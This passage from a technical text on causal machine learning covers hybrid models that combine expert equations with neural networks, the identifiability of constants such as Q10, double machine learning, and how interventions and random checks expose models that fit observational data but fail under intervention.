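A perfect score on the education rule can require little causal knowledge. The numerical code is another way of writing the level of education, so a decision tree can reproduce either one exactly from the other, and TabSCM would score zero violations whichever way the arrow pointed. Causal-TGAN, an adversarial generator that also uses a causal graph, broke this rule in 68.8% of its records, so having a graph does not guarantee success.

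Counting rule violations is more informative after an intervention. Suppose the graph for the loan applicants had an arrow from work experience to age, instead of from age to work experience. The model could learn the usual ages of people with each amount of experience, and its ordinary records would obey the rule about as often as the real ones. But do(age = 20) would leave experience unchanged, so the model would produce 20-year-olds with decades of work behind them. If the arrow ran from age to experience, the mechanism for experience would receive the new age and could adjust. The algorithm that TabSCM used on the loan data can leave the direction of some arrows undecided, and the program then has to choose one. Counting violations after do(age = 20) would reveal a wrong choice for this arrow, but the percentages in the table cannot.

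## Models that keep the expert equation and learn the rest

An expert who doubts part of an equation need not give up the rest. A hybrid model keeps the trusted part and trains a network to supply what is missing. Its simplest form is

x = f_expert(pa; θ) + g(pa) + u

Here g is the network, u is the noise, and θ stands for the constants in the expert equation, such as a pendulum's frequency. Training adjusts θ and the network's weights together. If the equation is nearly right, the network only has to learn a small correction. *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* (2026), for example, starts from a biomedical equation and uses networks to make up for terms that may be missing or wrong.

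The network can also be part of the equation. It may supply a quantity that has no known formula, or replace one rate in a differential equation, which makes the model a universal differential equation.

Experts often know something about the missing part and can restrict the network accordingly. They can fix the sign of the network's output by passing it through a function that is never negative. A training penalty can discourage a curve from falling where it should rise, but guaranteeing that it doesn't fall requires a network that cannot represent falling curves.

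Modelers can build a conservation law into the expert equation. *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for soil carbon. Its network uses a site's climate and soil properties to predict constants, such as the rates at which carbon moves through the soil, within ranges that experts consider plausible. A fixed equation then divides the carbon among 140 pools so that the inflow to each pool equals the outflow, which conserves carbon whatever constants the network predicts.

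### How a network can absorb an expert's constant

Adding an unrestricted network creates a problem for θ. If we replace θ with any other value θ′, the network can make up the difference:

g′(pa) = g(pa) + f_expert(pa; θ) − f_expert(pa; θ′)

The total is the same for every input, so the model fits equally well. The fitted value of θ then depends on arbitrary details of training and no longer measures anything.

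The respiration formula from the first section has the same weakness. With a reference temperature of 15 °C, it is

R = R_b · Q10^((T − 15)/10)

Q10 is the growth factor Q of the earlier formula. R_b, the base respiration, is the respiration at 15 °C. It varies with the season and other conditions in ways that no accepted formula describes, so a network supplies it. Suppose that the true values are R_b = 4 and Q10 = 1.5, but training settles on Q10 = 2:

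| Temperature | Respiration | True R_b, with Q10 = 1.5 | Learned R_b, with Q10 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 2.67 | 4 | 5.33 |
| 15 °C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 25 °C | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 35 °C | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |

At 25 °C, the learned R_b is 25% too low, which exactly cancels the error in Q10. The whole model therefore still predicts respiration correctly at new temperatures within the range of the data. But an ecologist who copied Q10 = 2 into another model, with R_b fixed at 4, would predict a respiration of 8 at 25 °C instead of 6.

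The network can compensate in this way only if its inputs carry information about temperature. Temperature itself is the obvious example, but the day of the year could work almost as well in a place where each date is equally warm every year. Where the weather varies from year to year, the data include warm and cool nights at the same time of year, and these determine Q10. The estimate becomes less precise as this variation shrinks. If the season explained 90% of the variance in temperature, the standard error of ln Q10 would be about three times as large as if temperature had the same variance but were independent of the season.

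Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal hybrid modeling with double machine learning*, simulated respiration from temperatures measured at a tower in Neustift, Austria, setting the true Q10 to 1.5. They fitted hybrid models to 100 datasets of each size. When the network received only seasonal inputs, the Q10 estimates approached 1.5 as the datasets grew. When it also received temperature, the estimates averaged between 2.1 and 2.3 at every dataset size, and their spread hardly shrank.

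Mathematically, any positive Q10 would have fitted the data. Cohrs and colleagues attribute the narrower range of learned values to the starting value of Q10, the network's built-in tendencies and the first steps of training. A modeller who trained several networks and found Q10 near 2.2 each time could easily think the data had determined that value.

### Estimating the constant separately

Cohrs and colleagues propose estimating Q10 before fitting the rest of the model. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

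ln R = ln R_b(season) + ln Q10 · (T − 15)/10

They then use double machine learning, a method from econometrics:

1. Train a model to predict ln R from the season.
2. Train another model to predict (T − 15)/10 from the season.
3. On cases that neither model trained on, subtract the predictions from the recorded values.
4. Fit a straight line to the leftovers. Its slope estimates ln Q10.

In effect, this compares nights at the same time of year. If Q10 is 1.5, respiration should be about 22% higher on a night that is 5 °C warmer than usual for the season. Small errors in the first two steps have little effect on the slope, because they enter it only as products of two errors. With Q10 fixed, a network can learn R_b even if temperature is one of its inputs.

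In the simulations, double machine learning approached the true Q10 faster than the ordinary hybrid. It was also less sensitive to dropout, a common technique that randomly disables connections during training to prevent overfitting and improve predictions. With dropout and little data, the ordinary hybrid substantially overestimated Q10, even when its network did not receive temperature as an input.

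The field test used 4,331 measurements from nights between 2003 and 2007. Plants do not photosynthesize at night, so the tower's reading of net carbon dioxide exchange measures only respiration. Double machine learning gave an average Q10 of about 1.41 with either neural networks or random forests. The ordinary hybrid's estimates averaged about 1.32, with single runs ranging from 1 to 2. They averaged 2.8 when its network also received temperature.

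An earlier study of many ecosystems found values of 1.41 ± 0.1, which supports the new estimate. But that study also removed seasonal effects, so a common cause of temperature and respiration that both analyses missed could bias both results.

The Q10 estimate also depends on a causal graph. Warm air can dry out an ecosystem, and lack of water slows respiration. Cohrs and colleagues hold the dryness of the air constant, so their Q10 measures only the direct effect of temperature. Predicting respiration under do(T = 25) would require adding the effect of drying.

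Double machine learning works only when the expert's part is a known function of one input multiplied by an unknown effect, which may vary with other inputs. Many differential equations do not have this form.

### Restricting what the network can learn

Restrictions on the network can also give a constant its meaning back. Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, study a protein that stimulates its own production and decays at a rate d:

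dX/dt = A(X) − d·X

If a network replaces the production curve A, any other decay rate d* fits equally well with

A*(X) = A(X) + (d* − d)·X

Keeping the decay term therefore gives no more information than letting a network learn the whole right-hand side of the equation. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) proves that broad classes of hybrid models have this defect.

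Suppose that the true production curve rises and then levels off. The table shows how much each restriction on the learned curve narrows the possible decay rates if it holds for every X above zero:

| Restriction on the learned curve | Decay rates that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Never negative | d* ≥ d − A(X)/X at every X |
| Never falls | d* ≥ d |
| Levels off at high X | d* = d |

The last result is less useful in practice because data cover only a limited range of concentrations. A learned curve could keep rising throughout that range and level off just beyond it, so a model with the wrong decay rate could still satisfy the restriction. Ruling this out requires data at concentrations where production has visibly levelled off.

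Additional measurements can help more than restrictions. In another of Loman and Baker's simulations, X stimulates a second protein, Y, and Y stimulates X. The production curve for X now depends on Y, so it can no longer simply absorb the decay of X. With measurements of both proteins, the hybrid recovered the decay rate and the curve almost as well as a model that was given the curve's formula. In a simulated insect population, by contrast, replacing the formula for the deaths of crowded larvae with a network made the other estimates much less certain.

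A modeller can check for this loss of information with a profile likelihood. The modeller fixes the constant at each of a series of values, refits everything else, including the network, and records the log-likelihood. The values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the best form an approximate 95% confidence interval. If the network in the respiration model received temperature, the profile for Q10 would be nearly flat.

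*When Everyone Can Build a Model* (2026) recommends reporting such a constant as a range. It also cites the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan, who warn that calibrated constants are best-fitting values, not estimates of the true physical values.

Fan and colleagues restricted the respiration model differently, replacing the ordinary network with a KAN and adding penalties that favour smooth curves and few inputs. In their simulations, the true base respiration depended on two measures of sunlight but not on temperature. All the models also received temperature as an input, which is strongly correlated with one of the sunlight measures. The table gives R² on test data for the harder of two simulations.

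| Model for base respiration | Total respiration | Base respiration |
|---|---|---|
| Network, smooth function to prevent negative output | 0.948 | −0.265 |
| Network, negative output set to zero | 0.961 | 0.949 |
| KAN with penalties, negative output set to zero | 0.961 | 0.993 |

The first network predicted total respiration well, but its estimates of base respiration were worse than using the average. The network in the second row differs only in how it prevents negative values. This change barely affected the predictions of total respiration but had a large effect on base respiration, which the researchers wanted to interpret.

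The KAN's success depends on the true relationship being simple in the way the penalties favour. If base respiration did vary with temperature, the penalties would tend to remove that dependence and distort the estimate of Q10 to compensate.

Conserving mass did not ensure that a model learned the right constants either. In simulations of soil carbon, a hybrid model with an ordinary neural network predicted the amount of carbon with an R² of 0.995, but the underlying constants with an R² of only 0.72. With a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), the values were 0.999 for carbon and 0.99 for the constants. On real soil data, the two versions predicted carbon about equally well, with R² values of 0.59 and 0.58, but the true constants are unknown, so the learned ones can't be checked against them.

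*Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) considers a similar problem in a model trained on the total water vapour leaving the land. This total is the sum of plant transpiration, evaporation from soil and evaporation of rain caught on leaves, and different splits among the three can fit it equally well.

### Penalizing the size of the learned part

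Another remedy is to use the expert equation to explain as much of the data as possible. In *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020) look for the model that fits the data with the smallest learned part, measured by its average squared size. They prove that exactly one such combination of expert equation and learned part exists if the functions the expert equation can represent form a suitable set, such as a closed convex one.

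They tested the method on simulated systems with incomplete equations. For a pendulum with friction, the expert equation included only gravity. The other two systems were a damped wave, without its damping, and a chemical system, with the spreading of the chemicals but not their reactions. The errors in the physical constants were:

| System | Incomplete equation alone | With a penalized network |
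|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction and diffusion | 67.6% | 2.3% |
| Damped wave | 10.4% | 0.31% |
| Damped pendulum | 13.2% | 4.0% |

The incomplete equations did badly because fitting them distorted their constants to make up for the missing effects. When a network is added to fit those effects, the constants no longer have to compensate, even without a penalty. In the chemical system, adding an unpenalized network cut the error to 6.4%, so most of the improvement came from the network and a smaller part from the penalty.

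Penalizing the size of the learned part can give a unique θ that is still wrong. Suppose a spring's force is 2s + s³ at stretch s, the expert equation is θs, and s is standard normal in the data. The smallest learned part is s³ − 3s, which gives θ = 5. That is the slope of the best straight line through the data, but an engineer who wanted the stiffness for small stretches would need 2. The penalty works well when the missing effect is only weakly correlated with the expert's term. In the pendulum, for example, friction depends on speed and gravity's pull depends on the angle, and the two are almost uncorrelated over many swings.

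*Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling* (Takeishi and Kalousis, 2021) extends the idea to datasets in which each recording has its own physical constants. An encoder estimates these constants and a separate code for the neural network. One penalty keeps the full model's output close to what the equation alone would produce. The others train the encoder to remove effects that the equation omits and to recover known constants from data simulated with the equation.

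The test systems were a pendulum with friction and an external force, and a substance that diffuses while a current carries it along. The expert equations covered only gravity for the pendulum and only diffusion for the substance. The table gives mean absolute errors over 20 trials.

| Model | Pendulum angle | Pendulum frequency | Concentration | Diffusion constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation only | 1.55 | 0.232 | 0.393 | 0.010 |
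| Hybrid, no penalties | 0.370 | 1.04 | 0.040 | 0.258 |
| Hybrid with penalties | 0.363 | 0.229 | 0.044 | 0.010 |

Without penalties, the hybrid reproduced the data well but made large errors in the constants. Adding the penalties removed most of those errors with little or no loss of fit. However, the equation alone estimated both constants as well as the penalized hybrid did, so someone who wanted only the constants would not have needed the network. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, the equation alone estimated the constants poorly, and adding the network improved the estimates.

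The network's learned code remains hard to interpret even when theory limits how much it can vary. *HAPI-EP* (2026), a hybrid model of the heart's electrical activity, includes a proof that the data determine such a code only up to an affine transformation, which can rescale, mix and shift its components. A doctor therefore could not read any one component as a physical property of the patient's heart.

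### Expert augmentation

Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation*, found that hybrid models with encoders often fail well outside their training data, even though the expert equation often still holds there. The equation for a pendulum works at any frequency, but an encoder trained only on slow pendulums may estimate the frequency of a fast one wrongly and give the equation the wrong constant.

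Their remedy, expert augmentation, uses the equation to make more training data:

1. Train the hybrid model as usual.
2. Choose, with an expert, a wider range of plausible constants.
3. Simulate new cases with these constants, using the equation and the learned part together.
4. Keep the learned part fixed and retrain the encoder on the real and simulated cases.

When applied to the methods of Yin and colleagues and of Takeishi and Kalousis, this approach cut prediction error outside the training range by a factor of up to about 100 on simulated pendulums, electrical circuits and a chemical system.

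They also tried it on 21 videos of a real double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. They trained the models on the last 16 seconds of each 40-second video, when friction had slowed the pendulum, and tested them on the faster first 12 seconds. The encoder had to estimate each arm's starting speed from a tenth of a second of partial observations. Augmentation improved the predictions of both methods and, for the method of Yin and colleagues, cut the error in the starting speeds by up to half.

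Augmentation assumes that the learned part also holds in the new range. If friction grows in proportion to speed in the training data but much faster at high speeds, the simulated cases will have too little friction, and the encoder will learn from inaccurate examples. The expert must also choose a range wide enough to include the cases that matter, but too wide a range can make the model worse on ordinary cases.

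### Interpreting the learned remainder

If the learned part of a hybrid model follows a clear pattern, the expert equation may be incomplete. In the pendulum experiment by Yin and colleagues, the squared size of the learned part was 132 when the equation left out friction and 8.5 when it included it. An expert could have identified the missing term by plotting the learned part against speed.

During the day, a measuring tower records only the difference between respiration and photosynthesis, so modellers have to separate the two. Cohrs and colleagues give an example from a grassland in Santa Rita in the United States, where rain fell in July 2010 after two dry months. Ecologists expect respiration to jump after such rain because water stimulates soil microbes. Two hybrid models, which learned respiration without a fixed formula, showed this jump when the rain came. Of the two standard methods,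 which use fixed formulas, one showed respiration rising before the rain and the other showed only a slow increase afterwards.

The learned part of a model does not always represent a term missing from the expert equation. Even when Yin and colleagues gave their model the exact pendulum equation, the learned part had a squared size of 2.3, because it corrected for a difference between the numerical methods used to generate the data and those used in training. For the double pendulum, Wehenkel and colleagues mention friction, vibration and errors in locating the arms in the video, and a network that improves the predictions may be correcting for any mixture of these.

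A hidden common cause or measurement error can also leave a linear remainder. In the earlier example with the unrecorded cause H, a hybrid that kept the expert's correct slope would learn a remainder of 0.5X. For measurement error, suppose Y := X + noise with no hidden cause, X is normally distributed, and the instrument that records X adds independent normal error with a quarter of X's variance. Y then rises by only 0.8 on average for each recorded unit of X, so a hybrid that keeps the correct slope of 1 learns a remainder of −0.2X.

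Further measurements can distinguish these explanations. Averaging four independent readings of X would shrink the second remainder to about −0.06X but leave the one from the hidden cause unchanged. Setting X to known values would remove both remainders, but one from a term missing from the equation would persist. The wind tunnel would be a good place to try this, using the simpler pressure models from Gamella and colleagues as the incomplete equations.

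## Failures outside the training data, and tests that reveal them

An intervention can give a mechanism a combination of inputs that never occurs in the data. In the digits example, strokes of thickness 3 are common, and so are intensities around 100. But thick strokes make a digit bright, so a digit of thickness 3 has an intensity of 100 only if its noise value is about five standard deviations below average, which happens less than once in a million digits. An intervention can still set the intensity of a thick digit to 100, and the network for the image then has to generate a kind of digit that was not in its training data.

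Where there is no training data, a network's output depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the details of training. This also holds for a mechanism with a single input. Far enough beyond the data, the output of such a mechanism continues in a straight line if the network uses ReLUs and levels off if it has one hidden layer of logistic units, regardless of how the modelled system behaves there.

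An expert equation also extrapolates, but an expert can say why and where it should hold. Malus's law applies at angles nobody has measured, provided the polarizers are close to ideal, whereas the respiration formula is reliable only near the temperatures used to fit it. A network comes with no such statement, so the modeller has to find its range by testing.

### Classifiers that learned the wrong rule

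Ordinary testing can miss this problem completely, as Sourena Khanzadeh and colleagues show in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. Each of their images contains three handwritten digits, called the pointer, the left digit and the right digit. The pointer selects the left digit if it is below 5 and the right digit otherwise. The label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. The ink ranges from green to red, and in the basic training set low digits are always greenish and high digits always reddish. A rule that reads the digits' shapes therefore gives each of these images the same label as a rule that reads their hues.

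The researchers trained standard image classifiers on these images, then changed one digit at a time, altering its hue or swapping it for a digit of the other size. They counted how often the classifiers disagreed with the shape rule. They also repeated the experiment with random hues for some of the training digits.

| Training images | No random hues | 1% of digits random | 10% of digits random |
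|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26.4% | 26.3% | 25.5% |
| 3,000 | 26.3% | 25.5% | 16.1% |
| 60,000 | 26.5% | 13.3% | 3.2% |

Without random hues, the classifiers made no errors on held-out images, and 200 times as much data did not improve their answers after edits. The hue and shape rules give different answers on 26.6% of the edits, so the classifiers had almost certainly learned the hue rule. With 10% random hues and 60,000 images, the error on held-out images was 0.4%. Choosing a classifier by held-out accuracy would therefore have favoured classifiers that did much worse under intervention.

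Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that every method that learns only from observations faces this limit. Suppose two models fit the data equally well but disagree about 40% of the possible interventions. Any prediction for one of those interventions is wrong under at least one of the models, so the method's error rates under the two models add up to at least 40%, and one of them must be at least 20%. In general, the worst-case error is at least half the largest disagreement between models that fit the data.

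More data lower this bound only if they include new combinations of inputs. In a simpler version of the task, the ink is either pure red or pure green, and only small green digits and large red ones occur. The data don't determine how a network would classify a small red digit or a large green one, which leaves four possible rules for each digit and 4³ = 64 for the whole image. For interventions that change at most two variables, the bound averaged 36%. This is a worst case, so a method whose built-in tendencies happened to favour shape could still do well, though nobody could tell from the observations that it had.

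### Choosing interventions that separate the candidates

Since observations cannot settle the matter, Khanzadeh and colleagues use a small number of carefully chosen interventions. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect every candidate model that fits the data.
2. Find the cheapest intervention, within a cost limit, for which two of the candidates predict different results.
3. Run it on the real system and discard every candidate whose prediction was wrong.
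4. Repeat until no intervention within the limit separates the remaining candidates.

If the true model is among the candidates, no step can discard it. The remaining candidates therefore match it on every intervention within the limit, including those nobody has run. The researchers call this guarantee a certificate. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman also looked for models that fit the data but disagree with each other. They used the disagreement to measure a possible error, whereas this method uses it to choose the next experiment.

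In the red and green version, an answer of 0 or 1 can at best halve the number of candidates, so distinguishing 64 of them takes at least six interventions. With edits to the image, the procedure never needed more than six.

With continuous hues, there are infinitely many candidates, and an optimization program searches all of them for disagreements. The researchers tested this version by auditing 18 specially built networks. Each network reduces each digit to a single number and outputs the number for the selected digit as a probability. The auditor knows this structure and has records of 3,000 images, but does not know how the numbers depend on shape and hue. Each certificate guarantees that the surviving candidates are within 0.05 of the network's output probability. Because the real system is a network, the researchers could check this guarantee by running every permitted edit.

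An edit's size is the total change in hue, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus 1 for each swapped digit. With a limit of 0.5, which permits hue changes but no swaps, certification took an average of 13.6 interventions per image out of about 212 possible. It took 7.6 for networks trained with hues that always matched, and 21.1 for those trained with half the hues random. Raising the limit to 1, which permits swaps, raised the average to 37.6 interventions out of 757. At the lower limit, running interventions at random until the candidates agreed took more than eight times as many interventions.

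All 1,728 runs in which the true model was among the candidates ended with a correct certificate. But each certificate covers only one image and only edits within the limit. Beyond the limit, the surviving candidates can still differ in any way.

### When a certificate is void

The guarantee does not hold if the true model is missing from the candidates. In the audits, it was missing for 4% of the images because the auditor estimated the range of possible readings from other people's handwriting. For those images, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

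Three networks built to mislead the auditor caused a worse failure. In every candidate model, the number computed for the pointer determines which digit the network selects. In these three networks, a separate component selects the digit without using that number, although its selection matches the number on every ordinary image. The certificates were still correct for edits to the image. But when the researchers also allowed interventions inside the network, such as setting the pointer's number directly, 97% of the runs with a limit of 1 ended with a void certificate.

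The procedure could not detect the error because it runs only interventions on which the candidates disagree, and all the candidates made the same wrong prediction about the pointer's number. Random interventions can detect such an error because they are chosen regardless of whether the candidates disagree. Twenty random interventions, run as a final check, refuted 69% of the void certificates. Choosing every intervention at random from the start exposed the problem in 97% of runs but took about three times as much work.

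If the certificate is wrong for a fraction ρ of the permitted interventions, about ln(1/β)/ρ random checks will catch it with probability 1 − β. A 95% chance of catching it requires about 30 checks if it is wrong for 10% of the interventions and 300 if it is wrong for 1%. If it is wrong for 6%, 20 checks have about a 71% chance of catching it. A modeller who can run 40 experiments should therefore keep some for random checks instead of using them all to separate the candidates.

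The method also needs a finite list of permitted interventions, and the work it requires can grow exponentially in the worst case. The audited networks had one number for each digit, whereas an ordinary network spreads such information over many units. Image edits take almost no effort, but 13.6 interventions on one patient would rarely be possible.

A direct inspection can sometimes replace many interventions. Suppose an alarm sounds if any of ten sensors trips or if its own switch is stuck, and all ten sensors have tripped. To find out by intervention whether the switch is stuck, an engineer would have to reset all ten sensors, but they could also find out by looking at the switch. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that this kind of evidence about a noise term can replace arbitrarily many interventions.

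### Hidden common causes

The certificates also assume that the modeller knows the parents of every variable. A hidden common cause breaks that assumption and leads to wrong predictions even for inputs like those in the training data. In the earlier example with the unrecorded cause H, a network learns an effect of 1.5 when the true effect is 1.

A modeller who suspects a hidden cause can calculate how much it would change the answer. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) does this by training a flow with a fixed correlation ρ between the noise terms of the cause and the outcome. Repeating the training for different values of ρ gives the average effect as a function of ρ. The reanalysis of the 1962 survey by Balgi and colleagues included a similar check. For the example with H, the function can be worked out by hand:

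effect of X on Y = 1.5 − ρ·√(0.75/(1 − ρ²))

| Assumed correlation ρ | Effect of X on Y |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 (the true value) | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 0.87 | 0 |

Every row fits the recorded data equally well. An expert who is sure that ρ lies between 0 and 0.5 can conclude that the effect is between 1 and 1.5. The effect would be negative only if the correlation ρ were above 0.87. The data can't determine ρ, so the conclusion depends on the expert's judgment.

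Overlooking a hidden cause also tends to make a method overconfident. *Iterative Identification Closure* (2026) presents a procedure for deciding which coefficients of a linear model can be determined from the graph and the data. When the graph left out 10% of the hidden causes, the procedure declared 94.8% of the coefficients identifiable instead of the correct 92.5%, and about 3.5% of those declarations were wrong. When the graph had missing or extra arrows, at most about 1% of the declarations were wrong. These figures do not measure how far off the resulting effect estimates would be.

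Few deep causal models allow for hidden causes. In their 2024 survey, Poinsot and colleagues found only five methods that do, and those methods require knowledge of where in the graph the hidden causes act.

### Wrong causal graphs

*Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a user gives a model the wrong causal arrows. Like CIDER-FM, its network learns in advance from many simulated SCMs. For each pair of variables, the user can specify that one causes the other, that it does not, or that the answer is unknown.

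In the simplest example, Y := 0.25T + noise, and the data fit either causal direction equally well. With no information about the direction, the network gives equal weight to an effect of 0.25 and to no effect. It predicts the right effect when given the correct direction, but when given the wrong one, it confidently predicts that changing T will not affect Y.

The researchers then corrupted the information about larger simulated systems. Predictions worsened quickly when causal statements were reversed, but only gradually when the same statements were replaced with "unknown". An expert who is unsure about an arrow should therefore mark it as unknown rather than guess, at least with a model that accepts incomplete graphs.

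A network that uses the graph well can lose its advantage when the graph is wrong. When *To do(x) or not to do(x)* reversed the arrows in the causal model of one set of digit images, the network's performance fell to the level of the worse of two methods that ignored causal direction.

Extra arrows usually do less harm than missing or reversed ones. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) tested a method for tracing an outcome back to its causes on simulated gene activity. Adding false arrows barely lowered the method's score, but the score fell from 79 with a quarter of the important arrows reversed to 62 with half reversed and 51 with three quarters reversed. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) explains that a network can learn to give an irrelevant input almost no weight. The network can't correct for a missing arrow in this way, because it never receives that input.

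But an extra arrow can widen the range of possible effects when there is a hidden common cause. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) gives an example in which a hidden cause affects both X and Y, and two other variables influence Y only through X. The data then limit the effect of X on Y to between 0.01 and 0.41. If the modeller wrongly adds direct arrows from both variables to Y, the variables no longer help to isolate the effect, and the range widens to between −0.35 and 0.67. The wider range still contains the correct one, but it also includes negative values, so the modeller can't tell whether the effect is positive.

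Some graph errors barely change the estimated effects. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) estimates how different kinds of image corruption affect a classifier's accuracy, and errors in the graph added less than 1% to the error of those estimates. A graph error changes an estimated effect only if it changes how the modeller should calculate that effect, so the number of wrong arrows is a poor guide to how wrong the estimates are.

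### Errors that grow along a chain

A model with the right graph can still go wrong through an accumulation of small errors. Suppose X₀ affects X₁, which affects X₂, and so on up to Xₙ. Each learned function is off by at most e, and no true function has a slope steeper than K. After an intervention on X₀, the prediction for X₁ is off by at most e. The prediction for X₂ is off by up to K·e because of the wrong value of X₁, plus up to e because of its own function. Continuing along the chain, with the noise held fixed, gives

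error in Xₙ ≤ e·(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

If e = 0.1, the largest possible errors are:

| Steepest slope K | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 102 |

These worst cases occur only if all the errors push in the same direction. If their signs were random, the typical error after ten steps would be about 0.32 for slopes of 1 and 59 for slopes of 2. Relative to the effect of raising X₀ by one unit, the worst-case error is smaller with slopes of 2. X₁₀ then rises by 1,024, so an error of 102 is only 10% of the effect. With slopes of 1, the effect and the worst-case error are both 1.

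*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) derives a similar bound for systems with several causal paths. The bound multiplies the error of a single mechanism by the sum of the upstream variables' total effects on the outcome.

A counterfactual can double the bound for a chain, because abduction uses each learned function a second time, at the original inputs. The calculation also assumes that every function is accurate to within e at the inputs it receives, but an unusual value early in the chain can give all the later functions inputs outside their support.

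*Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in tracing faults in cloud computing services. An engineer wants to know which component would have prevented a slowdown had it behaved normally. A counterfactual answer requires abduction from the faulty case, so the learned functions have to process abnormal values that are rare or absent in the training data. The researchers instead set the suspected component to a normal value and drew fresh noise for everything downstream, so the learned functions receive normal inputs. They tested only components that behaved abnormally while their parents behaved normally.

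The table gives the average share of true causes that each method ranked at the top of its list. The simulated results are averages over ten runs.

| System | Counterfactuals, no screening | Counterfactuals after screening | Fresh noise after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one cause | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nonlinear, additive noise, one cause | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nonlinear, additive noise, several causes | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
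| Nonlinear, other noise, one cause | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Nonlinear, other noise, several causes | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Real cloud service, high latency | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Counterfactuals worked perfectly in the linear system with one cause because the fitted model had the right form and so extrapolated correctly. In the nonlinear systems, much of the improvement came from screening. Fresh noise made a large difference only when the noise was not additive and there were several causes. In the real service, it made a moderate difference.

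Fresh noise also discards information specific to the case. Nagalapatti and colleagues point out that with additive noise and enough data, counterfactual estimates approach the truth, while the error of their method stops falling at about the standard deviation of the noise.

### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to train several networks from different random starts and compare them. In one test of *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, which chooses interventions to learn mechanisms, one run had a loss of about 1.73 for the mechanism X₅ = 0.2X₄², while the others had losses between 0.02 and 0.22. Comparing the runs would expose this failure whatever its cause. The bad run may have started with weights so small that training stalled on the flat part of the curve, or the program may have stopped experimenting on X₄ too early.

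Agreement between networks is much weaker evidence. The digit classifiers trained without random hues disagreed with the shape rule on 26.5% of edits, averaged over three random starts, which is almost exactly how often the hue rule disagrees with it. In an ensemble, the three networks would probably have agreed with each other on nearly every edit while still using the wrong feature.

Other methods build uncertainty into the prediction, as Han and colleagues do by averaging over possible graphs and mechanisms. Their method and that of Reuter and colleagues both assume that there are no hidden common causes. If one exists, the range of predictions can be wrong and still stay narrow.

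A program can also refuse to answer when an intervention takes a mechanism outside its support. The check has to cover combinations of inputs and every mechanism downstream of the intervention. Refusing does not protect against hidden common causes, which distort predictions inside the support. It may also rule out the interventions the user wants to explore, such as a dose that no patient has received.

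Where the network has no data, the modeller can return to the expert rule, but this is sensible only if the rule has independent support there. The switch can also create an artificial jump in the predictions. For the two enzyme curves compared earlier, switching from the network to the expert formula at a concentration of 1 would make the predicted rate jump by 0.17, even though nothing happens to the enzyme at that point.

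None of these measures replaces experiments on the real system. The audits by Khanzadeh and colleagues suggest using both interventions that distinguish between the plausible models and random interventions that could prove all of those models wrong. Where experiments are impossible, Poinsot and colleagues strongly advise against drawing causal conclusions from deep causal models without validation by qualified experts, although an expert's approval can be weak evidence.

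### When the expert rule is the weaker one

Falling back on an expert rule also has risks. A rule that counts all precipitation below 0 °C as snow is too simple, and a formula fitted decades ago may no longer describe a changed population or climate. The simplest equation for the wind tunnel greatly overestimates the pressure because it ignores the airflow. A network trained on measurements from the tunnel at random fan speeds could easily be more accurate, and its training data would already show the effects of interventions because the experimenters set those speeds.

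The evidence that replacing an expert rule improves predictions of real interventions is mostly indirect. CIDER-FM's lead in the light tunnel was within the margin of error, and the next-best method was a standard regression rather than an expert's equation. The simulations by Yin and colleagues are good evidence for correcting an incomplete equation with a network, but their models kept the equation rather than replacing it.

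The digit classifiers are a stronger argument for learning a function where no usable equation exists, since nobody can write down a formula that recognizes every handwritten 7. A network trained with random hues on a tenth of the digits learned to recognize shapes well enough to agree with the shape rule on about 97% of edits. The classifiers trained without random hues lacked variation in their training data, and in many systems an experimenter can supply it by setting some inputs at random.
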